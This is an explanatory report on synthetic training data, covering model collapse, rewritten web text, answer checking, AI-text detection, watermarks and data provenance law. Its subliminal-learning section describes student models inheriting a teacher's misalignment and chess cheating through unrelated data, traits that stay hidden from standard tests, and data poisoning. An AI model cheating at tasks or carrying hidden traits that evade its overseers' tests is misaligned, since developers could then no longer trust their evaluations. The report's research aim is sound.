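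Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to samples drawn only from the previous fit, its variance goes to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. They also trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on several generations of its own output. The later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but the damage was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation.

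Replacing all the data is an odd assumption, since nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, using language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. With replacement, the models got steadily worse. By the eighth generation, one was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, they did as well as the first model or better. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the healthy models learned from AI-generated text.)

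Accumulating data also gave the models more to train on. To check whether this explained the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the replacement datasets grow to the same size but kept them entirely synthetic. Models trained on these datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data helped beyond making the dataset larger.

They also proved that, for simple linear models, replacing the old data each generation adds the same amount of error every time, while accumulating data limits the total to about 1.64 times the first generation's error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends that limit to a wider family of statistical models.

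When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, however, the error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

### What researchers still dispute

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to a complete loss of variety. In the OPT-125m experiment, the error levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's, which counts as collapse under only some of these definitions.

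Schaeffer and colleagues expect that developers who keep real data will avoid runaway errors, but that models will still lose some rare material. In one simple mathematical model where each generation replaces the last, they calculate that people could train trillions of models on as much text as the internet holds before noticing the onset of complete collapse. However, models can lose specialized subjects such as maritime law long before they collapse completely.

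AI-generated text may be a greater danger to small languages than to English. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that AI-generated pages can easily outnumber genuine ones in such languages, and that filters meant to remove AI text may delete authentic but unusual writing instead.

A more technical dispute concerns small amounts of synthetic data. According to Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, even 1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. For a linear model with d inputs and a large number n of training examples, they put the error at roughly

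σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the answers, p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how far the synthetic source's answers are from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

The second term can be very small, though. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and the model has 100 inputs. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall to that level until the dataset has a million examples. If 20% is synthetic, the second term is 0.04, and the first term falls to that level at 2,500 examples. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories. Moderate amounts of good synthetic data slowed the models' improvement. The researchers predicted an eventual plateau but did not observe one.

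*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) seems to contradict Dohmatob and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because they assume different sources of synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, data accumulates and nobody can tell which items are real, yet the estimates still converge to the truth if each new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small. Their synthetic data comes from the latest model, which improves as real data arrives, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues assume a source that makes the same mistakes forever. A vendor that pads every delivery with output from the same chatbot is closer to Dohmatob and colleagues' case, since nothing the developer learns will correct the chatbot.

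Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, Turgeman and Tirer's estimate of the mean improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, and doubling the data halves its squared error. When 90% is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data.

The order of training may also matter. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), mixing synthetic and real data throughout training left a lasting error, while training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards reduced it. Small language models trained on Wikipedia text showed the same pattern. Poor synthetic data did harm, but adding more good synthetic data improved results.

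### Rewriting web text

Developers don't usually want a model to imitate the average web page, so generated text can be better for training than the text it came from. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when it is. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. It also wrote new "textbooks" from outlines and keywords taken from the web.

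With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and the best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Training on textbooks alone was clearly worse than training on web text, and a mixture that was two-thirds textbooks was also worse.

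Those speed-ups are relative to unfiltered web text, which is a weak baseline. Kang and colleagues also tested only one generation of training. They describe their evidence on model collapse as mixed, because rewritten text showed no sign of it while AI-generated textbooks caused some of the damage that the theory predicts. This may be because a rewritten page keeps the subject and facts of the original, while a generated textbook contains only what the model that wrote it learned in training.

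DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports even better results for its own method in *BeyondWeb* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 60% web text and 40% BeyondWeb text averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on web text alone. It matched the web-only model after 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion. This made training 7.7 times faster than with web text alone, and it was 2.7 times faster than with Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from Nvidia.

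DatologyAI benefits from these results, and the comparison somewhat favours it because the web text had received little filtering, while BeyondWeb started from a carefully selected part of a better collection. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of pages rather than the rewriting. In a separate test, rewritten low-quality pages raised a smaller model's score from 45.6% to 48.6%, and rewritten high-quality pages raised it to 49.2%. Rewriting seems to help even with poor sources, though it works better with good ones.

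At least one developer has relied on AI-generated data on a very large scale. DatologyAI curated all the pre-training data for Arcee's Trinity Large model and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, and most of the rest were multilingual text and code. DatologyAI supplied this data openly, and Arcee, its customer, described it as carefully curated.

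*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison of different kinds of AI-rewritten web text. The team, mostly from the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens by rewriting web pages in different formats. They mixed each kind of rewritten text in equal parts with good web text, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each mixture, and averaged its results on 12 tests.

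| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Half web text, half mathematics problems | 15.3 |
| Half web text, half tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half web text, half varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| DCLM, the best ordinary web collection tested | 13.8 |
| Half web text, half Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| The web text used for the mixtures, by itself | 11.8 |
| Half web text, half textbook-style passages | 11.8 |

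The scores are low because the models were small and trained briefly. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most existing ways of rewriting add little beyond good web text, since only a few matched DCLM. That seems slightly harsh, because seven of the eight existing methods they tested beat the original web text by more than a point. But a developer who could use DCLM would have no reason to pay for most of them.

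Using a larger model to generate the data hardly helped. Training on mathematics problems written by a 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for problems written by a 27-billion-parameter model. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than an 8-billion-parameter one. A vendor's claim to use the most powerful model is therefore weak evidence of quality, at least for rewriting. Writing correct solutions to hard problems presumably needs a more capable model.

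### Training on generated text alone

*It's All Training* (2026), from the startup Pleias, describes models trained entirely on generated text. To produce that text, Pleias used a leading AI model to write examples, then trained two smaller models to imitate them. One writes questions about a passage, and the other writes reasoning and answers using that passage and a related one. The two models wrote the SYNTH dataset, which contains almost 80 billion tokens, from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages.

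The process has several safeguards against repetitive or invented text. Asking one large model for questions produced too many similar ones, so Pleias randomly varies the questions' type, difficulty, language and imagined user. About 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always answer confidently. For arithmetic, a program changes the numbers in about 3,000 problems and recalculates each answer.

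A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests, and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions, than two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents. It came within 5 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open questions, despite training on far less text. It did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect from its narrow range of sources.

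Niklaus and colleagues got a much worse result for SYNTH. It scored 10.0, below both DCLM and the higher-quality part of FineWeb, another web collection. However, they trained their models for only 21 billion tokens and used different tests from Pleias. SYNTH also contains a lot of questions, answers and reasoning, which gives it an advantage on tests in that format. Pleias trained the web models on some questions and answers to reduce this advantage, but only briefly. SYNTH shows that generated text alone can produce a capable small model, but it is too early to say that it is generally better than web text.

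The benefit of adding generated text also shrinks as the amount grows. Microsoft researchers report in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* that gains from synthetic mathematics data fade at around 300 billion tokens.

### Checking generated answers

Developers can improve AI-generated data by discarding mistakes before they train on it. Suppose a model answers a share q of problems correctly. A checker accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The purity of the accepted data, meaning the share that is right, is then

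qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

The table assumes that the checker accepts 90% of right answers.

| Right answers before checking | Wrong answers accepted | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 86% |
| 40% | 30% | 67% |
| 60% | 30% | 82% |
| 2% | 10% | 16% |

If a generator is right 40% of the time, using a stricter checker improves the data more than switching to a generator that is right 60% of the time. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) also stresses that the checker matters as much as the generator. In its experiments, Llama-2 selected from its own output, and training on the selected data produced a better model than the original. But a small mathematics model gained nothing by selecting its own most probable answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of generated data worked better than unchecked data, and sometimes better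 than a full human-written dataset.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for buyers, because developers pay the most for tasks that models nearly always fail, and on those tasks even a good checker accepts more wrong answers than right ones. When only 2% of the answers are right, the checker can accept at most about 0.2% of the wrong ones if it is to reach 90% purity.

Mathematics and code come closest to this standard. A program can compare a number with the known answer, run code on many test cases, or check every step of a formal proof. This is cheap enough to allow many failed attempts. At $0.30 each, as in the earlier example of reasoning traces, 50 attempts for each accepted answer cost $15. Tests can still be faulty, as they were in SWE-bench Verified, and a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, since a random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question passes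 a quarter of the time.

No program can decide whether a contract review is wise or medical advice is complete, so a person has to judge. Suppose a doctor who earns $120 an hour spends ten minutes on each AI-written answer, with the error rates in the first row of the table. The doctor will accept 42% of the answers, and 14% of those accepted will still be wrong. Checking will cost about $48 per accepted answer, more than the $30 cost of careful human work in the earlier spot-check example. This gives a vendor a strong incentive to let the doctor spend only a minute on each answer.

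A vendor can use an AI judge, which is much cheaper, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the writer. If an answer must pass two independent judges that each accept 30% of wrong answers, only 9% of wrong answers get through. In the example, this raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 67% to 86%. If both judges come from the same model and make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on filtered data in a simple statistical model. Whether filtering helps depends partly on how biased and how selective the checker is. A judge that gives long answers higher scores, for example, will produce a dataset of long answers.

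Even a perfect checker can reduce a dataset's variety. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the vendor keeps every correct answer, 90% of the dataset will be answers to easy problems. This imbalance might contribute to a pattern in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), where Llama-3-8B trained on accumulated synthetic answers to school mathematics problems and got better at skills that were already strong but worse at weak ones. A vendor can reduce the imbalance by having the model attempt hard problems more times and by limiting how many answers it keeps for each easy one.

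### What distillation can add

Distillation works best when the teacher, meaning the model being copied, can do things the buyer's model can't. Suppose the teacher solves 60 of 100 tasks and the buyer's model solves 50, with 45 solved by both. The teacher's answers could help with the 15 tasks that only the teacher solves. But copying the teacher could make the buyer's model worse at the 5 tasks that only it solves, unless a checker removes the teacher's wrong answers.

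A young company with a weak model may therefore gain a lot from training on a leading model's output, as Pleias did. The company that built the leading model gains much less because it already has that model's knowledge, although output from a model with different strengths may still be useful.

Training a small model on a larger model's output doesn't transfer all of the larger model's knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models trained this way tend to produce false information and often fail on rare facts. It also cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources instead of many makes a model more fragile.

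AI-generated data can go beyond what the generating model could reliably produce alone, but only with an outside source of information, such as new documents or a program that checks answers. For example, a model can turn a new medical guideline into questions and answers. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts can't solve it reliably, but a checking program can pick out the correct attempt to use as training data. Without new documents, a checker or a stronger model to generate the data, the vendor is mostly selling what the chatbot could already produce, including its mistakes.

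### Sound datasets and padded ones

The same model can generate a padded dataset or a sound one at about the same cost. Suppose a developer orders 10,000 contract reviews. One vendor asks a chatbot to write a contract and review it, 10,000 times. Another starts with real contracts from many industries, has the model review each one, and pays lawyers to check the difficult clauses. Each review from the first vendor may look fine, but the set will probably repeat a few familiar kinds of contract.

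Good generated data takes planning as well as checking. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a method that uses one model to rewrite human-written documents as training data for another. The rewriter is trained on scores for how well it writes, how faithful it is to the source, and whether its output helps the other model learn. When the model learning from this data stops improving, SynPro updates the rewriter and produces a new batch aimed at what that model hasn't yet learned. A vendor couldn't easily do this without access to the customer's model, so developers may have an advantage in making their own data.

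Padding a dataset with generated text doesn't necessarily make a model worse. In a BeyondWeb experiment, DatologyAI simulated having only 10 billion tokens of web text for a training run that needed 20 billion. Repeating the text gave a score of 45.5%, having a model continue each passage gave 46.2%, and DatologyAI's full method gave 50.4%. A buyer who compared the continuations only with repeated text might have concluded that they were worth paying for. A fairer test would compare a vendor's data with what the buyer could generate in an afternoon using a one-line prompt.

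## Provenance: what buyers can trace, and what they miss by reading the data

Even if a developer receives 10,000 correct and varied answers, it matters whether a lawyer or a chatbot wrote them. This is partly because the developer paid for a lawyer, and partly because a model trained on a chatbot's text can pick up the chatbot's habits, even when the text shows no sign of them. Software has become good at recognizing long AI-written prose, but short AI-written answers and code are still hard to identify. The main disclosure laws don't require data vendors to reveal who or what made their data.

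### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model (the teacher) that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on 10,000 of the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained this way chose the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers with emergent misalignment also passed on their misalignment, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

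The usual explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, its first step goes roughly in the direction FΔ, where the matrix F measures how strongly those outputs depend on each change in the weights. The student's movement towards the teacher is proportional to

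Δᵀ F Δ

which is never negative. Learning the teacher's numbers therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, including whatever made it love owls. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee.

The pull can be weak, because the numbers may barely depend on the part of Δ that carries the trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why demonstrations typically need tens of thousands of examples. In the paper's tests, students that saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token recovered the trait almost exactly from a few hundred examples. Students that saw only the finished text, which is all that data vendors normally deliver, fell well short even with tens of thousands.

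In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. They used small Pythia and OLMo models, and compared each student with control students whose teacher had no favourite animal. The last column covers only the students that beat every control.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain in choosing the animal, in points |
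|---|---|---|
| Everything (two copies of one Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither, and different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually tiny. In one of the exceptions, a student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher gained 61 points.

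Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect would persist under ordinary training. Most experiments used LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when it had none.

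Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the "artifact" label in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully trained student 3%. But other ways of restraining training also strengthened the effect, as did adding more distinct examples. Full training needed far more data to pick up the trait. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect in a fully trained model, though a very small one. A company that buys a large dataset and uses LoRA to save money is probably the most exposed.

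The effect occurs with ordinary sentences as well as number lists. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose the favored animal more often, by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles, although the effect was small or unclear for three other animals. When the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A chatbot that tidies an expert's rubric could therefore leave a trace of its own preferences, even if every criterion is the expert's.

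Skills can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. When students were trained on those answers, their letter-counting scores rose from 27% to between 44% and 60%, depending on the setup. In another experiment, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess went from cheating in 11% of games to 58%. That student was trained on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, so the result is weaker evidence about purchased data.

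A trait can pass through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of student models, each on number lists generated by the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the original teachers to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. Without the model's standard instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity still showed the trait. A developer could therefore test a model and wrongly conclude that it had not inherited the trait.

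Purchased data could create these conditions by accident. If a contractor on an OpenAI project pastes in ChatGPT's answers, the new model may be trained on the output of a closely related model. A vendor might also generate data with an open model such as Qwen and sell it to a startup that is fine-tuning Qwen. But the student can only inherit traits the teacher has, so text from a well-behaved chatbot should do little harm. The experiments also used data from a single teacher, while a vendor's delivery may mix many sources.

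Rewording suspicious data does not reliably fix it. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), student models often acquired the trait from paraphrased data too, while a modified training method reduced the effect and kept most of the useful learning. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. Both require the vendor to know which model generated the data and to tell the buyer. Honest records would also help against deliberate tampering, since a small number of planted documents can alter a model's behaviour.

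### Recognizing AI-written prose

If the vendor doesn't say who wrote the data, the buyer can ask an AI model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models more than 36,000 documents, averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the fully AI-written ones and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, did equally well. (One member of the team works for Pangram, but the general-purpose models' strong results hardly help it sell detectors.)

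The advice to reviewers on OpenAI projects not to trust detection programs now looks too pessimistic for long prose. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents. At that price, checking all 100,000 items in the padded Beijing order would have cost at most a few thousand dollars, less than 1% of what the developer paid.

Mixed authorship is harder to judge. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, the leading models detected the AI's part about 80% of the time. Some of those edits changed only 2% of the words, so many of the misses may not matter to a buyer. Counting mixed text as AI-written also causes more human writing to be wrongly flagged. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a commercial detector flagged about ten times as many essays from before ChatGPT when the researchers counted "mixed"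 verdicts and less certain ones.

Models can sometimes identify which company's AI wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of stories and articles by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, the best result was 35%. Models usually misidentified text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Claude's, so a buyer who paid for Claude's output and received Kimi's might not notice.

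A dishonest vendor can use the same detectors to screen AI-written texts before submitting them. If each text had an independent 3% chance of passing, the vendor would need about 33 attempts to get one through. At a few cents to write and check each text, that would cost a dollar or two, compared with $30 for careful work in the earlier spot-check example. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a detector that flags a chatbot's style once will probably flag it again. Still, buyers would be wise not to tell vendors which detector they use.

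### Short answers

Many detectors score each token and take the average, which varies more when there are fewer tokens. Suppose a buyer sets a threshold that wrongly flags a share α of human passages of n₀ tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, show that if the average human score doesn't depend on length, the share at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that a share α of the distribution exceeds. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human passages at 200 tokens will flag about 12% at 50 tokens.

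Buyers can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each length, but will then miss most of the AI-written passages. The table shows results for Binoculars, the best of the three freely available detectors that Janga and Zhan tested. With the separate thresholds in the middle column, Binoculars wrongly flags about 5% of human passages.

| Length in tokens | AI passages caught, with a threshold for each length | Human passages wrongly flagged, with one threshold set at 200 tokens |
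|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 29% |
| 50 | 22% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 19% |
| 200 | 59% | 7% |

The newest general-purpose models might do better, but Desai and colleagues mostly tested much longer texts. Short texts will limit any method to some extent, since a good doctor and a chatbot may write exactly the same ten words.

A buyer can get around the limit by judging a contractor's work as a whole. Suppose a contractor submits 100 answers of 50 tokens each. Binoculars would flag about 5 if a person wrote them all and about 22 if a chatbot did. If the buyer investigates anyone with 12 or more flagged answers, it will catch about 99% of the contractors who always use a chatbot and wrongly suspect about 0.4% of those who never do. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. They won't be for someone whose natural style resembles AI writing, and Janga and Zhan note that several detectors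 tend to flag non-native English.

### Code and the base rate

Code gives a detector fewer clues than prose does because programming languages restrict how people can write. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize files in which AI wrote or substantially changed any part. It caught 48% of them on average while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written files. Six older methods, including Binoculars, caught fewer than 1% at the same false-alarm rate.

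How much a buyer can trust a flag depends on how much of the delivered code is AI-written. The table applies Xu and colleagues' rates to 10,000 files.

| Files involving AI | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 48 | 99 | 33% | 52 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 480 | 90 | 84% | 520 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 2,400 | 50 | 98% | 2,600 |

If a careful vendor's programmers rarely use AI, two out of three accusations will be false. The detector is better at estimating how much of a delivery involves AI than at judging one programmer. In the second row it flags 570 files, far more than the 100 or so it would flag in an entirely human delivery.

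Detectors also struggle with unfamiliar code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested a range of detectors on code from 77 models and judged them far from usable on new programming languages, new kinds of software and code of mixed authorship. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, a small test with 18 programming problems, Djire (2026) found that two dedicated detectors labelled nearly everything AI-written, so their accuracy was 50%, about the same as random guessing.

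### Watermarks

An AI company can make its model's output easier to recognize with a watermark. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Human text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If marked text uses it a share s of the time, a passage of n tokens gets a test score of about

z = (s − 0.5) × √n / 0.5

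With s at 60%, a 50-token passage scores 1.4 and a 400-token passage scores 4. About 8% of human passages would score at least 1.4 by chance, but only about one in 30,000 would score at least 4. Watermarks therefore work poorly on short answers too, as Janga and Zhan point out.

The watermark can also carry over into another model. In 2024 Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model on watermarked text, and its output carried a faint trace of the watermark. Vo and colleagues report that standard tests missed the trace, but a purpose-built test detected it with provable confidence.

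A watermark mostly benefits the company that owns it, because that company usually holds the key. The company could show that a developer had trained on its model's output, even if the developer had bought the data in good faith from a vendor who promised human work. The developer would learn of the problem only after training. A vendor can also avoid the watermark by using an open model that doesn't add one.

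### Records of the work

A vendor can record how somebody produced a text instead of studying the finished version. Xu and Malkin logged their survey participants' typing, clicks, mouse movements, tab switches, internet addresses and any text they copied or pasted. Copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use. But the researchers couldn't be certain who had used a chatbot, and they couldn't distinguish people who had one write an answer from people who had it correct their grammar.

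A long record of someone working is stronger evidence that a person did the work than a record of pasted text. If a lawyer opens a contract, reads it for 40 minutes and rewrites a clause three times, the record would be tedious to fake. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer would leave a different pattern, with few pauses or revisions. Software could also imitate a person's pauses and revisions. A vendor that pays by the hour already has reason to keep such records, and some developers will also pay for them.

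Screen recording can intrude considerably on privacy, since it might capture a doctor's private messages or a client's confidential contract. Xu and Malkin told participants exactly what they would record and paid everyone, including those they suspected of using AI. Contractors who need the income may feel less free to refuse recording. Velutharambath and colleagues also warn about penalizing workers based on unreliable signals.

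Removing workers' names from a dataset doesn't always make the workers anonymous. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from the text alone. A buyer might use a model this way to check that a well-known professor wrote an answer. It wouldn't work for most contractors, because models can rarely identify people who have published little online.

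### Missing paperwork

Even published datasets are often poorly documented. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led from MIT, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources in 2023. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were missing, and more than half of those listed were wrong. Such information is easily lost when people combine datasets and re-upload them.

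The group's next audit, in 2024, looked at websites whose text ends up in training data. Many of the most important sites had restricted the use of their text over the previous year, according to MIT Media Lab's *The Data That Powers AI Is Disappearing Fast*. In C4, a widely used web collection, the new restrictions covered about 5% of all text but more than a quarter of the text from the most important sources. A later audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80% of the material in widely used datasets came from sources that prohibited commercial use.

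These audits mainly show who may use the data, not whether a person wrote it. They also cover public datasets, where outsiders can trace the sources. Buyers can check a vendor's private dataset this way only if the contract lets them inspect the vendor's records.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. For models that were already on the market, developers have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data that the developer made or had others make. The developer must name the models used to generate this data if those models are on the market. For private datasets bought from other companies, a general description is usually enough, so the public may never learn which vendor supplied them.

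California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners and whether they bought or licensed any of it. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation in development, but they don't have to say how much synthetic data they used or which model generated it.

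Both laws apply to the company that develops the model, not to a firm that only sells data. If a vendor passes off a chatbot's answers as a doctor's, the developer may unknowingly publish a false summary. The developer's protection against the vendor comes mainly from their contract and fraud law. The developer could require the vendor to list every AI tool it used and to give a refund if the list is false, but the developer would still have to find out that the list was false.

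### Buying material from before chatbots

Another approach is to buy material that people created for their own purposes. ISBNdb, a company that finds printed books for AI developers, advertises old books as guaranteed to be free of AI-generated text, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. A 1995 print date is unusually good proof of a book's origin, but it doesn't show that the book is accurate.

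The trade in failed companies' archives has a similar appeal. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, began selling their data in April 2026 and has handled more than 150 deals, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*. The founder of one failed cryptocurrency startup received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its documents and messages. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, citing Forbes, gives a typical price of $10,000 to $100,000 per archive. The company that gave this estimate had earned just over $1 million from almost 100 archives, an average near the bottom of that range.

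Nobody wrote these messages to satisfy a data buyer, so padding is unlikely. But they may include AI-generated text, since employees of a company that closed in 2026 had probably been drafting emails and code with chatbots for years. A buyer who wants purely human work should check each message's date and give more weight to those from before late 2022.

The employees who wrote the messages usually have no say in the sale and get none of the money, which typically goes to creditors and investors. The flight attendants' union at Spirit Airlines objected to the sale of the airline's data, including 176,000 employee records, to Google. One lawyer called such data "legally radioactive". The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa says that no US federal law prohibits these sales, but that employers should get workers' express consent.

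Nobody has yet published a test of what these archives add to training. For a convincing test, researchers would train one copy of a model in a simulated office built from a real archive and another in an office of the same size invented by an AI model, then compare the two on tasks from a company neither had seen. They would train a third copy in a version of the real office where an AI model had reworded every message, to see whether any benefit came from the human wording or the recorded events.
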